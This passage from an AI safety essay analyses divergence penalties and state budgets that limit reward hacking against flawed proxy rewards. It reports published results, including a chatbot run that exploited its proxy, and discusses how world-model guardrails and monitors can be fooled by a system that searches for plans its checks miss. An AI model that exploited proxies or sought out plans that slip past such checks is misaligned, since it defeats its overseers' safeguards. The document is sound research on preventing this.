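| First carrier with probability 0.6 | 0.020 nats | 20 nats | 20 nats |
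| Strict alternation | 0.693 nats | 693 nats | 3.7 nats |

A limit of 0.05 nats per delivery allows the system that ruins the second carrier and forbids strict alternation, which keeps both carriers in business. A limit of 10 nats on the divergence over the final count does the opposite. A limit of 10 nats on the total divergence over actions forbids both systems.

In the first row, the last two columns agree because the ratio of a sequence's two probabilities depends only on how many deliveries each carrier got. Grouping the sequences by count therefore leaves the divergence unchanged. Chi-squared grows much faster than KL here, from 0.04 for one delivery to about 10¹⁷ over the final count, because a factor of 1.04 compounds 1,000 times.

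### The share of time spent in each state

The final count is an example of a state, a description of the situation at some moment. Many tasks have no natural final state, so researchers usually compare how much time two policies spend in each state along the way. The occupancy measure of a policy gives these shares. For a state s and an action a, it is

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(the policy is in s and takes a at step t).

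The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps have 63% of the weight. The factor 1 − γ makes the values of the occupancy measure μ(s, a) add up to 1. Summing μ(s, a) over actions gives a state-only version, called Z(s) in quantilal control. A policy's discounted average reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of μ(s, a) times the reward for s and a, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same discounted average reward.

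Like the KL over plans and actions, the KL between two occupancy measures has two parts:

KL(states and actions) = KL(states) + E[ KL(action choices in the state) ],

where the average E runs over the states that the optimized policy visits. The usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning contains only the second part. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, analyse both kinds of penalty, and their formulas show which reward errors each one covers. Let the error be the reward used in training minus the true reward, and let λ be the weight of the penalty. With a penalty on the full occupancy measure, a policy's true reward is at least its penalized score if the average of exp(error/λ) over the base's occupancy is at most 1. The training reward can then be too high by almost λ · ln(1/h) in a state where the base spends a share h of its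 time. With a penalty on action choices, the guarantee requires the same average to be at most 1 within each state. It fails if the training reward is too high for a whole state, whatever the agent does there.

A share of time is a poor measure of some harms. Suppose a system makes an irreversible payment in a single step, step 500, of every run. At γ = 0.99, that step accounts for 0.007% of the discounted time. If the clerk makes the payment in one run in a million, the payment adds 0.0009 nats to the occupancy KL. Adding a note to every later state that the payment has happened raises this to only about 0.09 nats. Comparing the final states, with the payment recorded, gives 13.8 nats, so a budget over final states suits such harms better.

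### A guarantee for a flawed reward

The main study of occupancy penalties is *Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley. They call the reward used in training a proxy, since it stands in for a true reward that nobody has written down. They define a good proxy as one that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, so it can be completely wrong elsewhere. For example, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times under ordinary driving, but a car that blocks a slip road can raise the average speed on the motorway while the cars behind it never arrive.

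Their Theorem 5.1 gives a lower limit on the true gain:

true gain/σ ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain/σ′ − √((1 − r²) · C) ]

- The gains are increases in discounted average reward over the base policy.
- σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards over the base's occupancy measure.
- r is the correlation between the two rewards over the same measure, and must be positive.
- C is the chi-squared divergence of the optimized policy's occupancy measure from the base's.

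The theorem applies only if the base policy visits every state-action pair that the new policy visits. The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base. The proxy minus r times the true reward then has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can change the average of this difference by at most √((1 − r²) · C), and rearranging gives the theorem.

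Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the worst case over all true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. In the same units, if the proxy gain is m, the true gain is at least r · m − √(1 − r²) · √(C − m²). The table compares the two limits for a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation.

| Chi-squared divergence | Limit from Theorem 5.1 | Worst case |
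|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

Both limits reach zero at a divergence of about 2.8. Beyond that point, the proxy gain no longer guarantees any improvement over the base.

The guarantee depends on the correlation, which a developer cannot measure without the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a result that helps somewhat when the proxy is a model trained on ratings. If the model's mean squared error under the base is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.9. They also show that for every correlation below 1, there is a problem where some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward but no policy gets a positive limit. Because the limit concerns average reward, it also permits a rare catastrophe if gains elsewhere make up for it.

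### Estimating the divergence

Developers can calculate action probabilities directly, but the occupancy measure also depends on how the environment responds. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it from runs, using a method they call occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO):

1. Run the current policy and the base policy, and record the state-action pairs that each visits.
2. Train a network, called the discriminator, to tell which policy a pair came from. If the training is perfect, its output is the log ratio of the two occupancy measures at that pair.
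3. Average the estimated ratio minus one over the current policy's pairs. This gives the chi-squared divergence.
4. Lower the reward for each pair in proportion to its estimated ratio, divided by the square root of the chi-squared divergence.
5. Update the policy on the new rewards, then start again.

On a simulated insulin-dosing task, they compared the discriminator's output with the exact log ratio and found that the two matched closely. They also limit how much the discriminator can change a reward, and drop the highest and lowest 1% of values when averaging in step 3. These measures keep training stable, but a harm that takes up less than 1% of the policy's time could disappear from the estimate.

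Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO trained its discriminator too little, so the policies still visited pairs that the base rarely or never visited. More discriminator training greatly reduced these visits. Liu and colleagues report that their discriminators found no such pairs in two of the tasks, but warn that the network may have missed rare events.

They also prove an error bound in which the part due to limited data shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving that part takes 16 times as many samples. The bound covers the average error under the base. If the estimated ratio is off by 1,000 at a pair where the base spends a millionth of its time, the average error rises by only 0.001. A bound of this kind therefore gives little assurance about the states where rare harms happen.

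### Results on five tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on tasks where training on the proxy alone was known to go wrong.

| Task | Base policy | Flaw in the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Control some of the cars merging onto a motorway | Imitation of a standard model of human driving | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys |
| Set lockdown levels in a simulated pandemic | Imitation of designed and real government strategies | Omits the political cost |
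| Dose insulin for simulated diabetes patients | Imitation of a standard controller | Puts the cost of insulin first |
| Answer prompts as a chatbot | Pythia-1.4B, fine-tuned on examples | A reward model of 70 million parameters replaces one of 8 billion |
| Water tomatoes in a small grid world | Policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random moves | Also rewards standing where all the tomatoes look watered |

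The next table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. Each penalty uses the weight that gave the highest true reward.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
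| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| State chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| State-action KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The insulin task shows the same kind of drift as the two carriers. With an action penalty, the policy tended to give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, because the proxy reward favors saving money. Each dose looked ordinary, but glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. None of the 21 action-penalty weights tested beat the base policy. Policies trained with state-action penalties performed nearly as well as the policy trained on the true reward.

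Some of that gap may come from training difficulties. A very strong penalty should return the policy to the base, which scores −72.6, but at the highest KL weight the action penalty scored −88.6 and the state-action penalty scored −118.5.

The traffic task is an exception to the general pattern. The state-only chi-squared penalty scored −2.18, barely better than the base and clearly worse than the action penalty's −1.29. Part of the problem may have been its weight. The next weaker weight tested, 2.5 times smaller, scored −42.24, so the best weight may lie between the two. Another possible reason is that the state-only version of Theorem 5.1 requires rewards that depend only on the state. Liu and colleagues report that the traffic rewards include acceleration, which the controlled cars presumably choose as an action. A state-only penalty would then leave out part of what the reward measures.

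For the chatbot, chi-squared was more reliable than KL. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with the base model's. The five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of comparisons, while the KL runs won between 12% and 54%, because one of the KL runs had learned to exploit the proxy.

Overall, the results favour state-action penalties, which beat both action penalties on all four tasks where the two kinds differ. But Liu and colleagues point out that a developer would not have the true reward to choose the weight with. Some training was also unstable, which the medians don't show. The five traffic runs with the state KL penalty had a median of −1.34 but a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one must have failed badly.

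### How action divergence limits state divergence

Limiting action divergence can control which states a policy reaches if the limit covers the total across all steps, although the insulin task may make this seem impossible. Let κₜ be the KL between the two policies' action choices at step t, averaged over the states that the optimized policy reaches.

1. The KL between the two policies' complete histories up to step t is κ₀ + κ₁ + … + κₜ, because both policies face the same environment, whose probabilities cancel out of the ratio.
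2. The state and action at step t are part of that history. By the data-processing inequality, their KL is at most the same sum.
3. The occupancy measure mixes the steps with weights (1 − γ)γᵗ. Forgetting which step a pair came from cannot raise the divergence, so the occupancy KL is at most Σₜ (1 − γ)γᵗ · (κ₀ + … + κₜ).
4. Each κᵢ appears in this sum at step i and every later step, and the weights of those steps add up to γⁱ. The limit is therefore Σᵢ γⁱκᵢ, the discounted total of the action KL.

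An action penalty normally uses the discounted average, (1 − γ) · Σᵢ γⁱκᵢ. Together with the two-part formula for occupancy KL, this gives

average action KL ≤ occupancy KL ≤ average action KL / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, which the insulin task used, the upper limit is 100 times the lower one, so an average of 0.01 nats per step allows an occupancy divergence of up to one nat. Maximum divergence has no such factor when the limit covers the whole run. If no history can become more than e^B times as likely, neither can any state at any step, so the maximum divergence between the occupancy measures is at most B nats.

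These limits hold for the real states and need no world model, but the total also includes harmless differences, such as strict alternation between the carriers.

Theorem A.5 in *Correlated Proxies* appears to contradict this. It covers every penalty that increases with an f-divergence between action choices, such as KL or chi-squared. The theorem states that for every such penalty and every correlation r between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy scores better than the base on the penalized proxy reward but worse on the true reward.

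The proof uses a good state and a bad state, and the proxy scores the bad one higher. The agent can move from the good state to the bad one but not back. Two more states, which no action affects, give the proxy the required correlation. From the good state, the base moves to the bad one with probability 1 − γ at each step, and the harmful policy moves there with twice that probability. When γ is close to 1, the harmful policy spends about a third less time in the good state than the base does.

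| Discount factor | Action KL in the good state | KL weight needed to make the harmful policy score worse than the base |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0039 nats | about 250 |
| 0.999 | 0.00039 nats | about 2,600 |

The rewards here are 1 and −1. As γ approaches 1, the action divergence shrinks towards zero, but the reduction in time spent in the good state stays about the same. In the theorem, γ is chosen after the penalty is fixed, so there is always a horizon long enough to make the penalty too weak. This is consistent with the inequality above, which holds for one given γ and has a factor of 1/(1 − γ) that grows at the same rate as the weights in the table.

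The theorem rules out a guarantee of doing at least as well as the base, but a total budget still limits how much worse the policy can do. If true rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discounted total KL is at most B nats, the average true reward can fall by at most √(2B). This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much probability a given KL can move. A total of 0.02 nats, for example, limits the fall to 0.2. A developer who knows the horizon can use this formula to choose the total, whereas a per-step weight copied from a shorter task may give almost no protection.

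### Chatbots and agents

For a chatbot that answers one prompt and stops, penalizing the occupancy divergence is the same as penalizing the reply divergence averaged over prompts. Here the prompt is the state and the reply is the action. The distribution of prompts is the same under both policies because each prompt arrives before the model does anything. This equality holds for KL, chi-squared and every other f-divergence.

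The KL result also holds if we treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the state records every action the model has taken. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the occupancy KL then equals the discounted sum of the action KL, the upper bound derived above.

They expect the two penalties to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools. Whether they do depends on how much of the history the state includes. If the shop defines the state as the full record of messages and tool calls, the occupancy KL still equals the discounted total, even though customers answer unpredictably. If the state contains only the current orders, payments and stock, many different histories lead to the same state, and the occupancy KL can be much smaller than the discounted total.

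The main practical argument for a state budget is that it limits where an agent's methods lead. Like a plan budget, it still leaves the agent free to change those methods, for example by looking up missing sofas in the carrier's tracking service. But it can only limit harms that appear in the state description. If the tracking service sells customers' addresses and the state doesn't record who holds them, the budget misses that harm.

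### When the intended policy is far from the base

A state budget also restricts good outcomes that the base rarely reaches. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested how serious this is in four small grid worlds. For each one they trained three agents:

- a cautious agent, trained in a version of the world where no exploit was available and then left unchanged;
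- a hacking agent, trained on the flawed reward;
- an intended agent, trained on the true reward.

They took the cautious agent as the base and scored every agent by its flawed reward minus λ times its occupancy divergence from the base. They then checked whether any positive λ ranked the intended agent above both others. They tried two divergences, KL and the square root of chi-squared, and two ways of turning each agent's learned action values into a policy with some randomness. The soft version makes an action more likely the higher its value, while the other takes a random action 5% of the time and the highest-valued action otherwise.

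The table gives the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable λ existed.

| Policy and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft, root chi-squared | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% random, KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% random, root chi-squared | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |

Sometimes no weight λ makes the intended agent score highest. Suppose the cautious agent earns a flawed reward of 10, the intended agent 12 and the hacking agent 20, and their divergences from the base are 0, 3 and 5. The intended agent beats the cautious one only if λ is below 2/3 and beats the hacking one only if λ is above 4, so no weight satisfies both conditions. If the hacking agent's divergence were 20, any λ between 0.47 and 0.67 would work. A suitable weight therefore exists only if hacking diverges much more from the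 base than good performance does. This may not be the case, because the divergence measures how unusual a policy's states are, and an excellent result can be as unusual as a harmful one.

The test is narrower than the table may suggest, because Opryshko and colleagues ranked three finished agents and did not train any agent with the penalty. Such training could find a fourth policy that improves on the cautious one while staying close to it, even if it falls short of the intended agent. In the tomato world of *Correlated Proxies*, training with the state-action chi-squared penalty raised the true reward from 5.86 to 9.17. But the base policy had learned from the true reward before Laidlaw and colleagues added random moves, so a good policy was probably close to it. The results also depend heavily on the method for turning the agents' values into policies. In Box Moving, changing that method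 took the same agents from no suitable weight in any run to one in 40% or 60% of runs.

Opryshko and colleagues used the test to support a different method, which doesn't penalize distance from a base. Before learning from a new experience, their agent trains one copy of itself on that experience and another without it. It rejects the experience if the first copy scores worse by the agent's current estimate of reward. In seven simulated tasks, this performed about as well as training on the true reward. But the method needs initial data that contain no hacking, and it cannot reject an exploit that already scores well by the agent's estimate.

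A developer who keeps the state budget can look for a base policy that is already close to what the task requires. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the base policy is nearly optimal, their limit on the true gain also limits how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. If the base policy does the task badly, the developer can instead leave the intended improvement out of the state.

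Suppose the shop wants sofas to arrive within two days, which the clerk manages in 1% of cases. Making this routine takes ln 100 = 4.6 nats if the state at the end of a case includes the delivery time. If the budget covers only payments, accounts and stock, the system can deliver faster without using any of it, as long as those stay the same. The shop then has to check for itself that faster deliveries don't cause harm, such as drivers working unsafe hours, because the budget doesn't measure anything that depends on delivery time alone.

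## Checking the world model behind predicted states

Laidlaw and colleagues estimated divergence from completed simulator runs. The simulator was the task itself, so their estimates had sampling error but no error from a mistaken model of the world. Such estimates describe a policy as a whole and cannot be used to stop a particular plan.

The furniture shop needs predicted states because it wants to stop a bad plan before any money moves. The system proposes a plan, a world model predicts the resulting state, and a program checks that prediction before letting the plan run. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, recommends using world models this way for agents that call tools, because each call changes records that the agent cannot observe directly.

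Every error in the world model carries over to the check. Suppose the model predicts the same ordinary delivery for the usual carrier and for a dishonest one that keeps the sofas. Switching to the dishonest carrier then produces a predicted-state divergence of zero.

### How model error enters the harm cap

For a given plan, let M(A) be the predicted probability that the final state falls in a set A, and let W(A) be the real probability. The model's total variation error on the plan is the largest gap between the two:

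ε(plan) = max over all sets A of |W(A) − M(A)|

The harm event is one of these sets, so the real probability of harm is at most the predicted probability plus ε(plan). Averaging over plans gives

true harm ≤ predicted harm + E[ ε(plan) ],

where the average E runs over the plans that the optimized system makes.

Suppose the model predicts that the clerk causes a serious loss once in a million cases, and the shop lets no predicted state become more than ten times as likely as it is under the clerk. The predicted probability of a serious loss is then at most 0.00001. If the model's error on the system's plans is 0.01, the harm cap is 0.01001, and the error contributes a thousand times as much to it as the predicted harm the budget allows. Even a system that matched the clerk's predicted states exactly would have a cap of 0.010001.

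The true rate may be much lower, because the error may concern something harmless, such as when the van arrives. If the shop fears a particular harm, it can replace ε(plan) with the amount by which the model underestimates that harm. But a state budget is attractive partly because it covers harms nobody has named, and for those the error must be small on every set of states.

Errors also accumulate over a plan. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) considers a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy that provably meets a safety requirement in this model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error of 0.01 per step, a 20-step plan could fail 18% of the time despite the proof. Keeping the total error to one in 100,000 over 20 steps would require a per-step error of about one in two million.

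### Why average test error is not enough

Developers usually test a world model on a fixed collection of plans, but the correction depends on the plans the optimized system makes. Suppose the shop tests its model on 10,000 of the clerk's plans. The model is completely wrong about ten plans that used a cheap carrier, which kept the sofas, and right about the rest, so its average error is 0.001.

Suppose a system now searches for the plan with the lowest predicted cost. The model predicts that the dishonest carrier will deliver on time for half the usual price, so the system always picks that carrier, and the model's error on the chosen plans is 1. The state budget doesn't prevent this, because the predicted state, "sofa delivered, carrier paid", is the most common one in the clerk's record.

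The errors need not follow any such pattern. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the model's estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors that average zero. The plan that looks best is overestimated by about 3.2 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.5 with only ten plans. Searching through more plans therefore makes the prediction for the chosen plan less trustworthy, even though the model hasn't changed.

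Limiting the plans themselves would make the test results apply to the system's plans again. If the system can be at most ten times as likely as the clerk to choose any given plan, the world model's average error on the system's plans is at most ten times its average error on the clerk's, or 0.01 in this example. But if the limit covers complete sequences of actions, it already caps harm without a world model.

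Tests of world models often leave this selection out. *SafePred* (2026) uses a world model as a guardrail, a check that can block an agent's action before it runs. For a fair comparison with other guardrails, the agent in its experiments proposes one candidate action at a time, so the results don't show what happens when a system picks the best-looking of many. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) point out in *False Prophets* that earlier work evaluated the average case. They report that existing text world models failed on up to 95% of inputs deliberately chosen to mislead them.

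### How well learned world models predict

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed measurements. It tested language models as world models in five text environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), a simulated online shop (WebShop) and replies to tool calls (StableToolBench). Given the real history and the next action, the model had to predict the next state and whether the task had succeeded. Only exact matches counted as correct.

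They tried ordinary language models with three worked examples in the prompt, and fine-tuned two small open models. The fine-tuning data were 40,000 recorded runs for each of the first three environments, 70,000 for WebShop and 160,000 single-turn samples for StableToolBench.

| Environment | Best prompted model | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Replay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
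| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0% | 48.9% | – |

The last column gives a ratio averaged over seven agents. Each agent acted inside the fine-tuned model, and Li and colleagues then replayed its actions in the real environment. The ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it acts directly in the real environment.

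Tool calls, the closest match here to the shop's software, had the lowest accuracy, partly because of the scoring. Exact matching rejects a correct prediction if it is worded differently. On a more forgiving measure of shared words, the fine-tuned model scored 79 out of 100 on StableToolBench. Exact matching also makes the TextWorld figure a lower bound. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by matching predicted states instead of comparing strings. On that test, its model beat one trained on the same data to reproduce the next state, so accuracy depends on the training objective as well as the data.

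Even the best result is well short of the accuracy that the shop's budget requires. In ALFWorld the unrounded accuracy was 99.87%, so the error rate for single-step predictions was 0.0013, which is 130 times the 0.00001 that the budget allows for a whole plan. ALFWorld is also a small closed world, and the model received a full description of its starting state. A shop can't describe its customers and carriers that completely.

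Some replays also show that the world model predicted success for plans that fail. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 100% of its runs inside the fine-tuned Qwen model, but only 69% of the same action sequences succeeded in the real game. The model's total variation error on those plans therefore averaged at least 0.31. All of GPT-5's replays succeeded, so a world model's reliability can depend heavily on which agent makes the plans. None of these tests measured rare harms, and the newest models in the comparison date from 2025, so later ones may predict better.

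*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a similar pattern for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs through the screen. Models identify the next state after one action fairly reliably, but are much worse at planning a whole procedure. The survey also reports that environment-driven changes and arithmetic are particularly hard to predict, and both matter to a shop whose payments run automatically overnight.

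*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested the final judgement that a check has to make. Guardrails were given the user's instruction, the current screen state and a proposed action, and had to classify the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. The best guardrail was right on 79.9% of 324 human-labelled examples. Its accuracy dropped substantially on the cases guardrails are meant for, which were actions from runs where the researchers had altered the environment to make a harmless instruction risky.

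General-purpose world models may spare developers the work of training their own. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses one model for seven kinds of environment, including web search, Android phones and desktop operating systems. Developers who adopted such a model would still have to measure its errors on their own software, because accuracy varied widely between the environments that Li and colleagues tested.

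### What guaranteed-safe AI asks for

Dalrymple and colleagues use "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals in which a system comes with a quantitative guarantee about its effects. Each proposal has three parts:

- The world model predicts what happens after each action. It may give a set of probability distributions instead of one, to represent uncertainty that nobody can put a number on. It should cover every future effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, err on the side of overestimating danger.
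- The safety specification assigns each combination of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. Ideally, the acceptable level of risk comes from public deliberation.
- The verifier computes that number or puts a bound on it. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

One scale ranks world models by how much safety each type would give. Level 0 is having no model, and Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, such as the language models that Li and colleagues tested. At Level 3, human experts have fully audited the model's causes and probabilities. At Level 4, a proof connects the model to the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. One system can mix levels, with a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

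A proof in this framework holds relative to the world model. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, distinguish verification, which means checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which means checking whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. The verifier does only verification. It can prove that the shop's system never pays a dishonest carrier in the model, but the proof is no evidence that the model correctly identifies which carriers are dishonest.

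A divergence budget would be the specification in this framework. It would assign 1 to a policy if the divergence of its predicted states from the base policy's is at most B, and 0 otherwise. If the world model gives a set of distributions, the policy would have to stay within the budget under each one. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that further optimization gains nothing. A yes-or-no budget meets this requirement.

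A divergence budget is attractive because it replaces a definition of harm with a trusted base policy and a description of states. Dalrymple and colleagues say that harm is difficult to define even for a chatbot's advice, because whether the advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about edge cases. A budget would also make some verification easier than in real life, since the developer can run three million simulated cases to look for a one-in-a-million state. But sampling gives only an estimate, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees require at least a known limit on how much of the state space remains unchecked.

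Neither *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* nor the current plan of Safeguarded AI, the main programme based on these ideas, proposes a divergence budget. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the programme. The nearest idea in its plan is an example specification in Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of May 2026. It sets an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. This specification still requires a definition of harm, and it compares the system with inaction instead of with a trusted policy.

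The framework's critics argue that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such systems are possible, so are sufficiently accurate world models. This is some reason to think that good models could exist, but it doesn't show that the people checking a plan would have one. A system might also be good at predicting whatever helps its own goal but bad at predicting the side effects that a safety check needs to cover. Dalrymple and colleagues also reply, more convincingly, that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model at least lets others inspect them.

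### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The programme has moved away from checking the plans of general AI systems. In its original 2024 thesis, it aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers", which would check outputs against a world model. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient.

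ARIA also cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialized AI systems to use its tools, and moved that part's £18 million to the tools themselves. David Dalrymple, then the director, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He expected many of the required capabilities to arrive soon without special funding.

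According to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has total funding of £59 million, of which £22 million goes to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA dropped a planned second call for projects that control physical systems, but the first group of projects will finish its work. Ammann expects the whole programme to end in late 2027.

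Software is a sensible place to start, because a program's code contains most of the rules that a world model needs. A business that deals with people and lorries is harder to model. The team on one continuing project, which models pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 professionals. That gives a rough idea of how much work it might take to build a careful model for a furniture shop.

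### Checks and what they cost

The easiest check is to compare the model's predictions with what happened under the base policy. Suppose the model predicts that the clerk causes a serious loss once in a million cases, but her record shows three in 30,000. If the prediction were right, the chance of three or more losses would be about four in a million, so the model is almost certainly wrong. A record of the same length with no serious losses would be much weaker evidence, because it would also fit a true rate a hundred times the predicted one. The record also contains only the clerk's plans, so a model can match it perfectly and still be wrong about a carrier she has never used.

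A developer can instead make the model overestimate harm on purpose. If the true probability of harm is never above the predicted one, the harm cap needs no correction for error. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this approach for people, whose behaviour is difficult to predict. The model includes everything a person might do, and the plan has to be safe in every case. But almost any plan can look dangerous if the model assumes that a customer might do anything.

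Overestimates of harm also raise the base's predicted harm, which loosens a relative budget. Suppose the model predicts that every unfamiliar carrier will lose the sofa, and the clerk uses such a carrier in one of every 1,000 cases. Her predicted rate of loss rises from one in a million to about one in 1,000. A tenfold limit then gives a cap of one in 100, which is no better than the cap with a model error of 0.01. The shop would do better with an absolute limit on each plan's predicted harm.

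Another option is to run several models and use the highest prediction of harm. If three models each miss 1% of dangerous plans and their errors are independent, all three miss the same plan only once in a million. Models trained on similar data are unlikely to make independent errors, though. If all such models miss the same one in 200 dangerous plans, adding more of them cannot bring the miss rate below 0.5%, and a system that searches for plans that pass the check will favour the ones they all miss. Using more models also rejects more harmless plans. If each model wrongly rejects 5% of them, again independently, three together reject 14%.

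The shop could also allow only plans that resemble those it has tested, with known carriers, familiar tools and ordinary sums. This removes many opportunities to exploit the model, but it also excludes new methods. Testing a new method is as slow as it is for an action budget, and by the end the shop hardly needs the model's prediction because the trials have measured the risk directly.

Shorter plans reduce the error too. An error of 0.1% per step adds up to about 2% over 20 steps and 0.5% over five. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, then checking it again or moving it to a safe mode. The check would miss harms that appear only after the period ends, such as a carrier going out of business months later.

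Ammann's thesis includes monitoring while the system runs, which compares observations with the model and flags anomalies. When the model turns out to be wrong, something else has to take over, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching the system off can be dangerous, as with a self-driving car on the road. For the shop, handing the case to the clerk would usually be enough. But monitoring detects an error only after its effects begin to appear, which is too late to stop an irreversible payment.

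None of these checks can show that a learned model's error on a new plan is as low as 0.00001. The model can still be useful as a veto on a system that already has an action budget. If every refused plan goes to a person who handles it safely, the veto cannot raise the probability of harm, however wrong the model is. Its errors may lead the shop to refuse plans unnecessarily or miss chances to stop bad ones, but the action budget's harm cap still holds.

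## Impact measures and quantilizing over outcomes

An impact measure is a penalty on how much an AI system changes the world. It compares the state the system brings about with a baseline state, usually the one that would have resulted if the system had done nothing. Like a budget over states, it depends on where behaviour leads, but it scores the size of the change instead of a ratio of probabilities and needs no trusted policy for comparison. A furniture shop could therefore use one even if it had no careful clerk, or if its clerk had never done the task.

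The system then maximizes

reward − weight × impact.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) splits the design of a side-effect penalty into two choices, the baseline state and the measure of deviation from it, which can go wrong in different ways.

### Three measures of change

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, take as their baseline the world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. To make that world a real possibility, they send the starting signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. The two worlds will differ in countless trivial ways, such as the positions of atoms, so Armstrong and Levinstein describe each world by a list of millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V stands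 for the whole list, one version of their penalty is

R = max over v of | P(V = v, given on) − P(V = v, given off) |.

They hope that no plan for gaining great power could leave so many variables undisturbed. KL divergence over complete worlds would be infinite, because a world that contains the running AI has probability zero if the AI is off. Grouping worlds by the values of the variables in V avoids this problem, as long as no variable records whether the AI is running.

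Because the formula is applied to one value of V at a time, it can understate a change that is spread over many values. Suppose V has a trillion equally likely values when the AI is off, and the AI moves the world to a trillion entirely different ones, also equally likely. R is then only 10⁻¹², while the total variation distance, which is the largest gap in probability over sets of values, is 1.

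R also excludes effects that nobody could predict. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, the AI gives a capricious voter apricots for breakfast instead of biscuits, and this happens to decide an election. They don't want to count this as high impact, since many small things could have swung a vote that close.

A harder problem is that useful work is also an impact. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting a success that could have happened anyway. Suppose the AI picks one of 1,000 stocks, and success means that the chosen stock beats all the others. If the AI were off, the stock would be chosen at random. With the exemption, the penalty compares only worlds in which the pick succeeded. Making that success certain would normally use ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats of a divergence budget, but with the exemption it uses none of the budget. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the exemption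 doesn't make the AI's message safe.

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, counts lost options. Let R(x; y) be how easily an agent in state x could get to state y. It is 1 if x and y are the same state, and otherwise it shrinks with the number of steps needed. For a current state s and a baseline state b, the penalty is

d(s; b) = average over all states y of max( R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0 ).

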